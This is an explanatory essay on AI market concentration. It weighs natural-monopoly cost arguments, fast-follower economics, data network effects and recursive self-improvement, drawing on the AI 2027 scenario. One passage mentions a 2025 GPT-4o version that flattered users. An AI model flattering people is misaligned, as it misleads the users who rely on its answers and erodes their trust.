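# Could One Firm Monopolise Powerful AI, and When Does AI Help Small Firms Enter Markets?

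## The two questions and the terms they use

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do essentially all the cognitive work that people can do. Several leading AI companies are trying to build it, and economists, lawyers and technologists disagree about who would hold economic power if one of those companies succeeded. In one scenario they debate, a single company owns the only AGI, and every other business has to pay whatever it charges. In the other, a person with an idea and little money hires expert AI labour, later adds robots, and takes customers from firms thousands of times larger.

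In a 2023 Brookings working paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, the economists Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models may end up with one producer or a handful, because a model costs a great deal to build but very little to run for one more customer.

*The Gentle Singularity*, a 2025 essay by Sam Altman, gives the hopeful view. Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and so has a commercial interest in AI. He imagines robots mining minerals, driving trucks and running factories to build more robots, and the cost of intelligence falling towards the cost of electricity. Engineers used to mock "the idea guys", who had a plan for a company but no team to build it. Altman thinks they will get their chance. He also hopes that no one person, company or country will control superintelligence too tightly.

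Small versions of the hopeful picture already exist. Nolan (2026), in *Solo founders are using AI to do the work of entire teams*, describes Maor Shlomo, who spent four months alone building Base44, a tool that lets people make software by telling a chatbot what they want. It took in nearly $1.5 million within a month of its launch in February 2025, and Wix bought it that June for $80 million. Shlomo is an awkward example of the person without capital, because he had already built a venture-backed company of more than 100 people. Dana Snyder, a consultant to charities with no technical training, fits better. She used AI coding tools to build a software platform in six months and is still her company's only full-time employee.

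### Two markets

The two pictures are compatible because they concern different markets. One concerns the market for AI itself, in which OpenAI, Google and others sell access to models. The other concerns thousands of markets, such as those for tax advice, furniture and phone games, in which firms use AI to make and sell something else. One company could be the only seller of AGI while the firms that buy from it stay small and numerous, just as a town with one electricity company can have forty bakeries. The reverse could also happen, with twenty AI suppliers undercutting one another and a single giant retailer making the best use of them all.

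Vipra and Korinek had the first of these combinations in mind: one or a few model producers, with many firms across the economy adapting those models to their own purposes. OECD's *Competition in the age of AI* (2026) likewise separates the developers of AI from its users, because competition works differently for each. (The OECD is an organisation of mostly rich countries that does economic research for its members.)

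Still, what happens to the sellers of AI affects the buyers. In *Who Wins AI?*, Gahntz (2026) sorts possible futures by how interchangeable models become and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Firms that make applications do well if models are cheap to build and much alike. If models are expensive and differ a lot, a few developers hold the advantage and can squeeze the firms that depend on them. In the scenario Gahntz calls "Brent Crude AI", after the oil, only very rich companies can produce models, but buyers hardly care whose they use, which leaves an opening for application makers. Gahntz does not assign probabilities to these scenarios, but they show that the number of suppliers is not enough to predict how their customers will fare.

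### Monopoly and market power

A monopoly is a market with one seller, and an oligopoly is a market with a few. Market power is a firm's ability to keep prices above cost, or quality low, without losing its customers to rivals. Nearly every business has a little. The US Department of Justice gives the example of a dry cleaner whose nearest competitor is some way off. American courts use "monopoly power" for something much larger, which the Supreme Court has defined as the power to control prices or exclude competition. The US Department of Justice's *Competition and Monopoly* adds that this power has to last. A company that had the best AI model for only five months would not have monopoly power.

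A monopoly can also be legal. According to the US Department of Justice, a firm breaks US monopolisation law only if it wilfully acquired or maintained its power, not if it grew through a better product, business skill or historical accident. A company that reached AGI first through better research could therefore be a lawful monopolist, so strict enforcement would not be enough to rule out an AI monopoly.

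Even a sole seller of AGI would face a limit on its prices, because customers could fall back on older AI and, at first, on human workers. The price of AGI for a given job could not go far above the cost of getting the job done some other way. The seller might still make a very large profit within that limit. If AGI cost a hundredth as much to run as a person costs to employ, a monopolist could charge half a salary and keep nearly all of it.

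Barriers to entry protect such a position. They are costs or obstacles that a new firm must overcome but an established one need not. The Brookings paper lists scarce talent, data, computing power and intellectual property among the barriers in AI.

### What the AI companies sell

Companies build a model by training it, which means a computer adjusts the model's internal numbers, called parameters, over a vast number of examples or practice problems. The developer pays the large cost of training before making any sales. Inference means running the finished model for users, and each use adds to its cost. In *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, the philosopher Goldstein and the law professor Salib (2026) compare this cost structure with that of nineteenth-century railways, which also had enormous fixed costs and a low cost for each additional unit of service. Such costs can produce a natural monopoly,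 a market that one firm can serve at lower total cost than two or more could. Goldstein and Salib deny that AI is one.

Their denial depends on the distinction between frontier and open-weight models. A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and by their count only three or four companies build them. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek have released such models, and Goldstein and Salib argue that these consistently match the frontier models of six months earlier at a fraction of the training cost. A firm that keeps up in this way is called a fast follower. Whether fast followers limit the leader's market power depends on how many customers would accept a model six months behind the frontier. A law firm drafting contracts may accept one, while a company trying to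 out-research a rival may not.

Definitions of AGI differ on whether it includes physical work, which matters to small businesses. Korinek and Vipra (2024) use the usual definition, the ability to perform any cognitive task. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* uses a wider one, a technology that can replace human workers in all tasks, including physical ones. AGI in the usual sense would do a founder's legal work, programming and design, but not physical work such as loading a van. A founder who wants to compete in manufacturing would have to wait for a further step, machines that build machines.

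### The AI supply chain

Every model is part of a supply chain, the layers of the industry that run from chips through cloud computing and models to applications. Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, call one organisation upstream of another if it provides inputs that materially enable the other's AI work, and they call the recipient downstream. They used about 13,000 public documents to trace links among about 9,700 organisations.

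ASML, a Dutch company, is far upstream. It is the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the circuits of the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures the chips. Its leadership said in 2024 that 99% of the world's AI accelerators, the chips specialised for AI, used its technology. Nvidia designs chips that other companies manufacture. OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure* cites estimates that put Nvidia's share of graphics processors for AI, the most widely used type of accelerator, above 80%. Amazon Web Services is a cloud provider, which means it rents out computing power from its data centres. Scale AI supplies data for training. Anthropic trains models and sells access to them. Applications such as Base44 are at the downstream end, followed by the people and businesses that use them.

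Some of these layers have one supplier and others have many. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, scored them on the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of each firm's percentage share of the market. A market with one firm scores 10,000, and a market with four equal firms scores 2,500. US agencies call a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce it.

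| Layer | Index | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|
| Leading-edge lithography | 10,000 | 1 |
| Advanced chip packaging | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| High-bandwidth memory | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Cloud computing | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Use of frontier models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |

The bottom row is somewhat suspect because it measures whose models people use, across a dozen providers. If the market consisted only of the companies able to build the very best model, and there were three of equal size, the score would be 3,333. Readers also cannot tell from the index why a market is concentrated. Akimitsu repeats the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that a high score may mean only that efficient firms have won customers.

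The upstream figures are harder to dispute, since chipmakers have no substitute for a lithography machine. They show that a firm can dominate one layer while the next has many competitors. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, a 2025 analysis of AI supply chains, calls this horizontal integration.

 Vertical integration means that one firm works in several layers at once. Google designs AI chips, runs a cloud business and trains models.

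Economists disagree about whether that is a danger. Goldstein and Salib point out that Google's chips brought new competition to Nvidia. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* warns that such firms can favour their own products and make it hard for customers to leave. The most serious worry is foreclosure, in which a supplier denies or worsens access to an input to weaken its competitors. An application maker faces this risk whenever its model supplier also sells applications.

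### What could produce a monopoly, and what could help small firms

Costs might favour a single AGI supplier, and so might a lead that feeds itself. Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Neural Network Effects* describes how a winning firm could use its advanced AI to speed up work on the next generation, a process known as recursive self-improvement. People who expect a monopoly commonly add three conditions that would keep rivals from catching up:

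- **Weak antitrust enforcement.** Regulators could let the leader buy its competitors or tie up chips and computing power in exclusive deals. The OECD brief recalls that competition eroded in search engines and social media, and warns that AI could go the same way if authorities do not enforce competition along the whole chain.
- **Locked-up intellectual property.** Patents or well-kept secrets could stop others from reproducing the leader's methods. The leader might also block distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one so as to copy its abilities cheaply.
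- **Researchers tied to one firm.** Much know-how sits in people's heads. If pay or contracts keep the best researchers in one company, the knowledge stays there too.

How much these conditions matter depends on costs. If one supplier is cheaper than several, a monopoly could arise even if regulators were vigilant and researchers changed jobs every year. Otherwise, something has to hold back rivals, including those abroad. The OECD finds that the overwhelming majority of leading models come from the United States or China, so lax US enforcement would not by itself remove Chinese competitors. *AGI will result from an ecosystem not a single firm*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, objects on different grounds that a developer of AGI needs outside capital, suppliers and paying customers, which limits how far it can get ahead on its own.

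The main claim on the other side is that AI reduces the money and staff a person needs to start a business. According to the OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and Competitive Dynamics in Downstream Markets* (2025), AI takes over routine cognitive tasks and helps less experienced workers with harder ones, so a small team can do what once took a large and skilled one. This lowers fixed costs and therefore the minimum efficient scale, the smallest size at which a firm can produce about as cheaply as its larger rivals. The note cautions that many of its examples come from press reports and are only illustrative.

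Nolan also reports that AI bills at lean startups can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars a month, and that solo founders have a harder time in businesses with physical supply chains or heavy regulation. Small teams predate the current AI tools. J.P. Eggers, who teaches entrepreneurship at New York University, told Nolan that fifteen or twenty years ago companies less than a year old had seven to nine people, and that even two or three years ago they had only three or four.

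A deeper difficulty for small firms is that large firms can use the same AI. Cheap expert labour gets a newcomer into the market, but it gives no advantage over an incumbent who pays the same price and already has customers. Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* discusses an extreme version of this argument, in which AI does the founder's work too. People can then no longer get ahead by starting a business, everybody's capital grows at the same rate, and those who began with none stay behind. The post also gives reasons to doubt this conclusion, one being that voters might tax large fortunes much more heavily in such a world.

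No one has yet observed a market for AGI, so all the evidence on these questions is indirect. Theory can show which assumptions lead to monopoly, but not whether they are true. Market data cover prices, market shares and how long a lead lasts, but only for models that fall short of AGI. The OECD found no significant rise in market power among firms that adopted older, non-generative AI, but that result can't safely be extended to machines that can do nearly any office job. Legal records cover what courts and regulators stopped or allowed, but only in the cases that somebody brought. Business registrations cover large numbers of new firms, but many of these firms never find a customer, and interest rates or a pandemic can change the count as much as AI does. Experiments provide the best evidence of cause and effect, because researchers can give AI to randomly chosen businesses and compare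 them with the rest. But a business may gain in such a trial because its rivals don't have the tool, and that advantage could disappear once they do.

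## Cost theory: is one supplier of AI cheaper than several?

Natural monopoly is a claim about costs, so economists can state it exactly. Let C(Q) be the lowest total cost of producing a quantity Q. Costs are subadditive if, for every way of dividing the output between two firms,

C(Q1 + Q2) < C(Q1) + C(Q2).

This puts the definition of a natural monopoly into symbols.

If training a model costs a fixed amount F and each use costs c, one supplier is always cheaper than two. A single firm spends F + c(Q1 + Q2) to supply Q1 + Q2 uses. Two firms that each train their own model and supply Q1 and Q2 uses respectively spend 2F + c(Q1 + Q2) in total. The difference is F, the cost of the second training run, regardless of the size of the market or how customers are split between the firms.

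Goldstein and Salib object that high fixed costs and low running costs are not enough to make one supplier cheaper than several. In their example, once a ping-pong ball factory reaches capacity, a second firm may be able to build the next factory as cheaply as the first firm could. This is true of factories, but a trained model has no such capacity limit. Its developer can copy the parameters onto more chips and pay only for the chips. A single supplier might not be cheaper if its running cost per use rose as it grew, for example because it had used up the cheap electricity. But a large developer can usually rent machines in the same places as a small one.

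In the strict sense, AI models do have the costs of a natural monopoly, and Goldstein and Salib partly concede this. Their better argument is about how much extra it costs to have more than one firm. They take $1 billion as the cost of training a model like GPT-5 and $5 billion as the cost of running it for ChatGPT's users. Both figures are rough, and the first is speculation that they repeat. One firm would then spend $6 billion, while two firms splitting the same customers would spend $7 billion, about 17% more. The extra $1 billion is real waste, but competition could easily save customers more than that through lower prices. Four firms would spend $9 billion, 50% more than one.

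A lot depends on what F includes. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that developers pay repeatedly for training, evaluation and updates, so the fixed cost recurs. The research that precedes a training run also belongs in the fixed cost of staying at the frontier, because a company that stopped doing research would soon fall behind. Goldstein and Salib say in a footnote that frontier companies lose a great deal of money, mainly because of research, development and growth. If F were $5 billion a year instead of $1 billion, two firms would spend $15 billion against one firm's $10 billion, and the waste would be much harder to dismiss.

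The test also applies only when both firms sell the same thing. Without that condition, every novel would be a natural monopoly, since writing one book and printing it for everybody is cheaper than writing two. Real products are seldom identical, so lawyers argue about how strictly to apply the definition. McNish (2026), in the *Vermont Law Review*, objects that natural monopolies are never found in practice under the strict version, and proposes a five-part test for deciding which services to regulate as natural monopolies.

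### How many firms can survive

Subadditivity identifies the cheapest arrangement, but a market may not end up with it. To predict the number of firms, economists need a model of how firms compete. In one standard model, published by Antoine Augustin Cournot in 1838, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy all the output. The university lecture notes *Static Models of Oligopoly* use this model to work out how many firms will enter a market.

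Let the price be P = a − bQ. Here a is the most that any customer would pay, Q is the total sold by all firms, and b sets how fast the price falls as sales rise. There are n identical firms with unit cost c, and each pays F to enter. A firm that produces q earns

q(a − bQ − c) − F,

and it chooses q to make this as large as possible, taking its rivals' output as given. When every firm does so, each produces (a − c)/(b(n + 1)), and the price exceeds unit cost by (a − c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives each firm's profit before it pays F, which is (a − c)²/(b(n + 1)²). New firms keep arriving until that profit only just covers F. Rearranging,

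n + 1 = √((a − c)² / (bF)).

Suppose (a − c)²/b, which measures the size of the market, is 100. If F is 1, the square root is 10 and the market supports nine firms. If F is 4, it supports four firms. If F is 25, it supports one firm, which breaks even.

Monopoly sets in well before F reaches 25. Two firms in this market would earn about 11 each before fixed costs, so both would lose money if F were 12. A single firm would earn 25 and keep 13 after paying its fixed costs. Fixed costs can therefore leave room for only one firm even when they are well below the value of the whole market, and that firm can be very profitable.

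Because of the square root, the number of firms grows more slowly than the market. Going from four firms to nine takes a market four times as large. The lecture notes cite Bresnahan and Reiss, who found the same pattern in real markets in 1991. The formula depends on a straight-line demand curve. Corchón and Fradera, in *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium*, studied more general versions, in which higher demand can lead to a decrease where the simple model predicts growth.

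More firms are not always better, either. An entrant takes some of its customers from existing firms, so its profit overstates what it adds to the economy. In one example in the lecture notes seven firms enter a market that would do best with three. The same calculation for a market of size 100, with F equal to 1, gives these results:

| Number of firms | Gap between price and unit cost, as a share of a − c | Total fixed cost | Combined gain to buyers and sellers |
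|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 36.5 |
| 4 | 20% | 4 | 44.0 |
| 9 | 10% | 9 | 40.5 |

The monopoly avoids duplicate training costs but still produces the smallest gain, because its high price drives customers away. Four firms produce a larger gain than nine. A single firm selling at unit cost would produce the largest gain, 49, but it would never recover its training costs from customers. The Brookings paper makes the same point about AI in a footnote, which notes that one producer would be the most efficient in principle but would gain substantial market power in practice. So even if one supplier is cheapest, people are not necessarily better off with one.

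The outlook for entrants is worse if firms compete by cutting prices on identical products (Bertrand competition). Each firm undercuts the other until the price falls to unit cost, and neither recovers its fixed cost, F. For any F above zero, anyone who expects this will not build the second ping-pong factory, so the owner of the first can charge what it likes. The incumbent is therefore safer when potential entrants expect a fiercer price war.

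Cournot's assumption suits an industry that must order computing capacity long in advance, while Bertrand's suits one with idle machines. In *Concentrating Intelligence*, Korinek and Vipra (2024) judged that the AI market of late 2024 was close to Bertrand competition, since many observers thought prices barely covered running costs. Yet at least four companies were near the top, and many more were just behind.

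One explanation is that their products were not identical. Korinek and Vipra offer another, drawn from the history of digital platforms such as Facebook and Amazon. Many firms entered those markets and lost money for years, each hoping to be the survivor. Eventually most gave up, and the ones that remained earned monopoly profits. If AI follows that path, today's cheap models are a stage on the way to monopoly. Truth on the Market's *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn’t* (2026), from an institute sceptical of tougher antitrust enforcement, stresses that several years into the boom nobody has demonstrated durable market power. This is some evidence against a coming monopoly, but weaker than it seems, because the platforms also went through years of real competition before most firms gave up.

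### Fixed costs that grow with the market

So far we have treated F as given, but AI companies choose how much to spend on training, taking one another into account. Sutton's *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* examines what happens when firms can choose such costs, using evidence from twenty food and drink markets in six countries. A sunk cost is money that a firm cannot get back if it leaves the market. It is endogenous if its size depends on the firms' own decisions, as with spending on advertising or product quality.

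Suppose that a better product draws many more customers and that a firm can improve its product by spending more up front. Winning those customers is worth more in a larger market, so each firm spends more on its product and its rivals have to match it. This spending absorbs the extra revenue and leaves little room for new firms. Large cities, for example, tend to get bigger and better-stocked supermarkets rather than proportionally more leading chains.

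By the entry formula, a market of size 100 with F equal to 4 has room for four firms. If the market grows a hundredfold and F stays at 4, there is room for 49. If competition drives F up a hundredfold too, there is still room for four.

AI development looks a lot like Sutton's case. Researchers have found scaling laws, which predict how much a model will improve as its developer uses more computing power to train it. Korinek and Vipra observe that these laws make investment less uncertain. A developer knows roughly how much quality its spending will buy, which an advertiser usually does not. They also cite an estimate that spending on computing power for frontier systems had tripled every year for fifteen years.

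Korinek and Vipra concluded from this that the number of developers a market of a given size could support was shrinking fast. But they noted that the market was also growing, and that it was unclear whether investment requirements or expected profits would grow faster. Sutton's theory suggests that the two will roughly keep pace, because firms spend more when they expect higher profits. That points more to a lasting handful of firms than to a single one. In TalksOnLaw's *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, Tejas Narechania, a law professor at Berkeley, allows for both natural monopoly and "natural oligopoly".

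The escalation stops if customers no longer care about the improvement. Goldstein and Salib stress that returns to computing power diminish steeply, and say that doubling a model's performance takes several orders of magnitude more computing power. But a small gain in performance can be worth a lot on a long task. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 98% of the time will finish about 13% of such tasks. At 99% it will finish about 37%. A customer who needs those tasks done would pay well for the extra percentage point, and a developer would spend heavily to supply it.

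### The case for natural monopoly

In a legal paper written before ChatGPT was released, *Machine Learning as Natural Monopoly*, Narechania (2022) argued that some applications of machine learning may be natural monopolies, particularly where development and computing costs are especially high and network effects are strong. A network effect means a product becomes more valuable as more people use it. He compared such applications with railways, electric grids and telephone networks, whose rates and service governments regulated. He conceded that software costs little to develop compared with a power plant and a grid, so duplicating it wastes less. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote with Ganesh Sitaraman, extends the argument to the AI supply chain, parts of which it describes as already monopolistic or oligopolistic.

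The 2023 Brookings paper applied the idea to foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. It predicted one or a few leaders at the frontier and intense competition among the models behind them.

*Evaluating Natural Monopoly Conditions in the AI Foundation Model Market* (Schmid, Sytsma and Shenk, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, uses five criteria: similar products, economies of scale, sunk costs, network effects and economies of scope. It counts training compute, data and research as fixed costs, and inference compute as a less significant variable cost. Inference has since become a larger part of the total. In Goldstein and Salib's example, it costs five times as much as training. The larger inference's share of total cost, the smaller the proportion a second developer adds to it.

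Economies of scope exist when one firm can make two products together for less than two firms could make them separately. Korinek and Vipra divide a developer's costs into the initial training of a general model, the much smaller cost of adapting it to each use, and the cost of running it. The same model can edit prose, plan a holiday, check computer code and give health advice. If the general model costs 100 and each adaptation costs 5, one firm could cover ten fields for 150, while ten specialists who each trained their own general model would spend 1,050 in total.

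Specialists can get round this by renting or downloading somebody else's general model and paying only to adapt it. They often hold the data they need to do so. The Brookings paper gives the example of a healthcare provider with years of treatment records. OpenAI would have to buy such records if it wanted to offer healthcare itself. Economies of scope therefore favour having few general models, but they do not require one company to run hospitals, travel agencies and law firms.

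Recent writers have made broader versions of this argument. Crane (2024), in the *New York University Law Review*, expects AI to end the economic order based on mandated competition, with some new form of regulation replacing it. *AI and the Economy* (2026) argues that AI-intensive industries tend towards concentration because average costs fall as output grows, which favours larger firms. But falling average costs alone don't imply concentration. They occur in any business with a fixed cost and constant running costs per unit, including many with dozens of competitors. The size of the fixed cost relative to the market limits the number of firms.

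### Fast followers

Goldstein and Salib's main reply is that fast followers should continue to spend much less than leaders, for two reasons. First, better training methods keep reducing the cost of reaching any given level of ability. An Epoch AI estimate they cite is that this cost halves every eight months. Second, returns to computing power diminish, so a model slightly worse than the best can cost far less.

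Goldstein and Salib's leading example is DeepSeek's V3. GPT-4, the best model of 2023, cost over $100 million to train, and V3 outperformed it in late 2024 after a training run that cost little more than $5 million. These figures are now dated, and critics said at the time that the $5 million left out the research that made such a cheap run possible. Goldstein and Salib answer that OpenAI's figure leaves out research too, and that now the work is done, anyone can build a model like V3 for about $5 million. That is a good answer for a follower that only wants to match V3, but one that wants to keep up needs a new model every year, and has to pay for new research or find someone to copy.

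They also ask readers to imagine that the cost of laying railway track in the nineteenth century had halved every eight months. A few years after the first line opened, a competitor could have built its own for a fraction of the price, and the first company's advantage would have disappeared. But the imaginary railway never improves, whereas the leader in AI keeps building more capable models at greater expense. Training costs for the largest models double every eight months, according to another Epoch AI estimate, which Goldstein and Salib cite in a footnote.

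Together, the two estimates imply that staying a year behind costs about an eighth as much as leading. Suppose the best model today costs $1 billion to train. At that rate of doubling, the best model of a year ago cost about $350 million, and better training methods now let a follower match it for about 35% of that, or $125 million. Staying only six months behind costs about $350 million, more than a third as much as leading.

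So the discount is large, and Goldstein and Salib are right that it makes following much easier than leading. But the follower pays a constant share of the leader's costs, which keep growing. If both trends lasted another four and a half years, leading would cost roughly $100 billion and staying a year behind would cost about $12.5 billion. That would be a hundredfold increase in the cost of staying a year behind, even though the cost of matching any particular old model would have fallen almost to nothing.

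Someone must also be willing to fund the follower, especially if it gives its model away. Korinek and Vipra explain why Meta did so with Llama. Meta earned its money from advertising, so a free model did not undercut its main business, and it had started so late that it could become important in AI only by giving its model away. Those reasons can justify spending a few hundred million dollars, but a company's shareholders might object to spending $12.5 billion. A government that wanted its own supply of AI might still pay that much.

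The trends may not last. The Brookings paper repeated a projection that the computing cost of training one model would exceed the whole of US GDP by 2036 if models kept growing at the same rate. Such projections from before 2025 are useful mainly as a reminder that extrapolation can mislead. Korinek and Vipra note that no sector can outgrow the economy for ever. If frontier spending levelled off while methods went on improving, a follower's costs would stop growing too, and the case for a natural monopoly would be much weaker.

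Followers also shorten the time in which a leader can earn back its investment. Goldstein and Salib welcome this, citing work by the economists Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt which suggests that innovation is greatest when firms face enough competition to push them but can still profit from what they invent. A few months of high prices, followed by cheap imitation, might be about right, but it might also be too little to support several leaders. If sales of the best models before followers catch up cover the cost of one training run but not two, only one company will remain at the frontier, with many followers behind it.

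The same difficulty affects Goldstein and Salib's scenario for 2045. Four AI companies each take in $10 trillion a year, and competition keeps prices so close to the cost of running the models that each company makes a profit of about 1%, or $100 billion. If training and research have to be paid for out of that margin, each company can spend at most $100 billion a year on them. That may be enough, but in Goldstein and Salib's own ping-pong example, firms that sell at running cost cannot recover the cost of their factory.

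Followers would still be useful to customers. As Goldstein and Salib say, a leader can charge monopoly prices only for jobs that no freely available model can do. Like the Brookings paper, they expect a few firms at the frontier and lively competition behind it, but they disagree with it about how much of the market the frontier will be worth. That share may be small if the best model is a chatbot slightly better than last year's. But the first AGI might be the only model that can do most office work, at least until the followers caught up, and the leader could use that time to speed up its own research.

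### User data

People join a social network because others are already on it. N users can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, so the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the membership. (Goldstein and Salib overstate this by saying "exponentially".) A ChatGPT user, by contrast, gains almost nothing directly when a neighbour signs up. Any network effect in AI has to work through data: users' conversations help improve the model, which attracts more users, who supply more conversations.

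Korinek and Vipra accept that this loop exists but do not think it is the main source of improvement. They also cite the economist Joshua Gans, who showed that learning from data can even favour the firm that is behind, if the returns to extra data diminish quickly enough. The leader's hundredth million conversations may improve its model very little, while a follower gains a great deal from its first million. Mercatus Center's *Is Data Really a Barrier to Entry* adds that developers can use open datasets and buy commercial ones in a competitive market, so an incumbent's private data matters less than regulators fear.

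Goldstein and Salib go further and argue that user data has become nearly irrelevant. Developers now improve their models mostly by reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at hard problems whose answers a computer can check, such as math problems, and training strengthens whatever produced the correct answers. Progress therefore depends on how many good problems and virtual environments engineers can build, rather than on users' chat histories. In 2025 OpenAI had trouble with a version of GPT-4o that flattered people. Goldstein and Salib take this as a sign that training on user preferences can quickly make a model less useful.

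This is a strong reply to the network-effect argument. Reinforcement learning weakens the leader's hold on users, but it also raises F, because a developer must pay for the engineers and computing power to build thousands of environments and run models through them before it sells anything. The Brookings paper pointed out in 2023 that simulated environments and computer-generated data make data a lower barrier to entry but computing power a higher one.

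User data may also become important again. Goldstein and Salib consider an AI that learns an electrician's work by watching through a camera and directing a person's hands. They doubt that this would count as user data, since the developer might have to pay the person, and they doubt that the volume of data would matter more than well-designed rewards. AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, are a harder case for their argument. A chat leaves little more than a thumbs-up, but an agent that spends a day repairing a company's software leaves a record of every step, whether the tests passed, and whether the company kept the change. This record is close to the graded practice that reinforcement learning needs, and the supplier with the most customers would collect the most of it.

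Whether that would produce a monopoly depends on Gans's condition, and probably varies by trade. A supplier probably learns little from its ten-thousandth routine invoice, but one with few customers might never see rare faults in industrial machinery. Customers can also affect the outcome. A manufacturer that regards its repair records as a trade secret can refuse to let its AI supplier train on them, or can sell them to the supplier's rival.

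### Products that differ

Goldstein and Salib's last reply is that AI models are not interchangeable. Some users find Claude's personality less frustrating than ChatGPT's, and one model may write better code while another is better at mathematics. Customers may keep paying for both even if one is cheaper or better on average. In the theory, differences between products weaken price competition, so several firms can charge more than running cost and recover what they spent on training.

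But a single company can also sell varied products. Economies of scope let it train one general model and adapt it at little extra cost into terse and chatty versions, or versions for programmers and lawyers. Variety therefore protects rivals only if they offer something the leader cannot, which rules out easily copied differences such as tone. A foreign leader cannot serve a hospital that refuses to send patient records to foreign companies, and no leader can be its own customers' second supplier in case it fails or raises its prices.

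AGI would remove some of the current differences between AI suppliers. If two companies both had it, customers would have less reason to use one for code and the other for mathematics. Once both companies had paid for training, competition between such close substitutes would push the price down towards running cost. This would benefit customers but discourage further entry, because an investor who saw two AGI suppliers fight over price, with neither recovering its training costs, would have little reason to fund a third.

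## Growth models: can an early lead become permanent?

In the cost calculations, followers stayed a fixed six months or a year behind the leader. Recursive self-improvement could widen that gap. The first company to automate AI research would have the equivalent of many thousands of extra researchers, and rivals that still relied on people would fall further behind every month. On this argument, that company becomes the only supplier that matters, even if others can copy last year's model cheaply.

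*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025; reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum by the user Manuel) turns the argument into a month-by-month story about a fictional leading company, OpenBrain, whose rivals are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain trains its AI above all to help with AI research. By early 2026, its algorithms are improving 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. This rises to 3 times as fast in January 2027, 4 times in March, 10 times in June and 50 times in September. Better algorithms account for only about half of ordinary AI progress, and the rest comes from adding computing power, so improving algorithms 10 times as fast speeds up overall progress about fivefold.

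In July 2027 the trailing American companies release models that come close to what OpenBrain had in January. They are six months behind, no further than when they started. But by the story's multipliers, OpenBrain has made more than two years of ordinary algorithmic progress in those six months, so the same lag in time is now a much larger gap in ability. If AI ability doubled every year, a leader six months ahead would be about 1.4 times as good as its follower. If it doubled every month, the same leader would be 64 times as good.

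Customers care about the gap in ability, so a leader could monopolise the most valuable work even if its lead in time did not grow. A rival deciding whether to continue cares more about the time lag. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect research at such speeds to hit diminishing returns within weeks or months, and a follower that kept going might reach the same plateau half a year later. To keep its monopoly, the leader would have to use that half-year to block the followers, for instance by buying up chips, or to find the next set of methods before they caught up.

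OpenBrain also has fewer chips than its American rivals put together. In August 2027 it has 20% of the world's computing power for AI, while American companies together have 70%. The trailing firms lobby for regulation to slow OpenBrain down, but they fail because the president sides with OpenBrain. Officials draw up a contingency plan to take the rivals' data centres and give them to OpenBrain, which would raise its share to 50%. So even in this story, recursive self-improvement doesn't eliminate OpenBrain's domestic competition without the government's help.

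The AI 2027 scenario is a story, not evidence, and 2027 was only the most likely year for AGI in the forecasts behind it, whose medians were somewhat later. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they raised this to about 75% in July 2026. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, then estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that this would put AI-driven acceleration five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development.

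METR's estimate is good evidence that the feedback exists, but it covers only one company. If OpenAI and Google have had a similar boost, all the leading developers are advancing faster and none is pulling ahead.

### When research speeds itself up

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) use elasticities to work out when AI research would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay the same.

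Better algorithms affect the discovery of further improvements in two ways. Directly, each discovery can make the next one easier or harder. Indirectly, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps with research. Cunningham and colleagues show that the strength of each feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it, and that the strengths of the two loops add up. Let a be the elasticity for the direct loop. Let c be the elasticity of AI capability with respect to algorithmic efficiency, and r the elasticity of the pace of discovery with respect to AI capability. Research keeps accelerating on its own if

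a + rc > 1.

When a + rc is above 1, a 1% improvement in the algorithms speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, so the growth rate rises. When it is below 1, the growth rate falls unless somebody adds researchers or chips. For example, if a is 0.4 and c is 1, progress slows when r is 0.5, because the total is 0.9, and accelerates when r is 0.7, because the total is 1.1. In industries from farming to semiconductors, a has been well below 1 because new ideas become harder to find, so AI would have to make up the difference for growth to accelerate. Because r and c multiply, a low value of either weakens the whole loop. An AI that writes code ten times faster adds little if every experiment has to wait for chips.

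Cunningham and colleagues quantify the condition by rewriting it so that the product of three terms must exceed 1. The first term, the return to research, is about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both been roughly tripling every year. The second is the gain in AI capability from better algorithms. Capability on an Epoch AI index rises about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assume that an equal gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect. The third term, the increase in research effort from each extra point, must therefore exceed 1/6.5, or about 15%.

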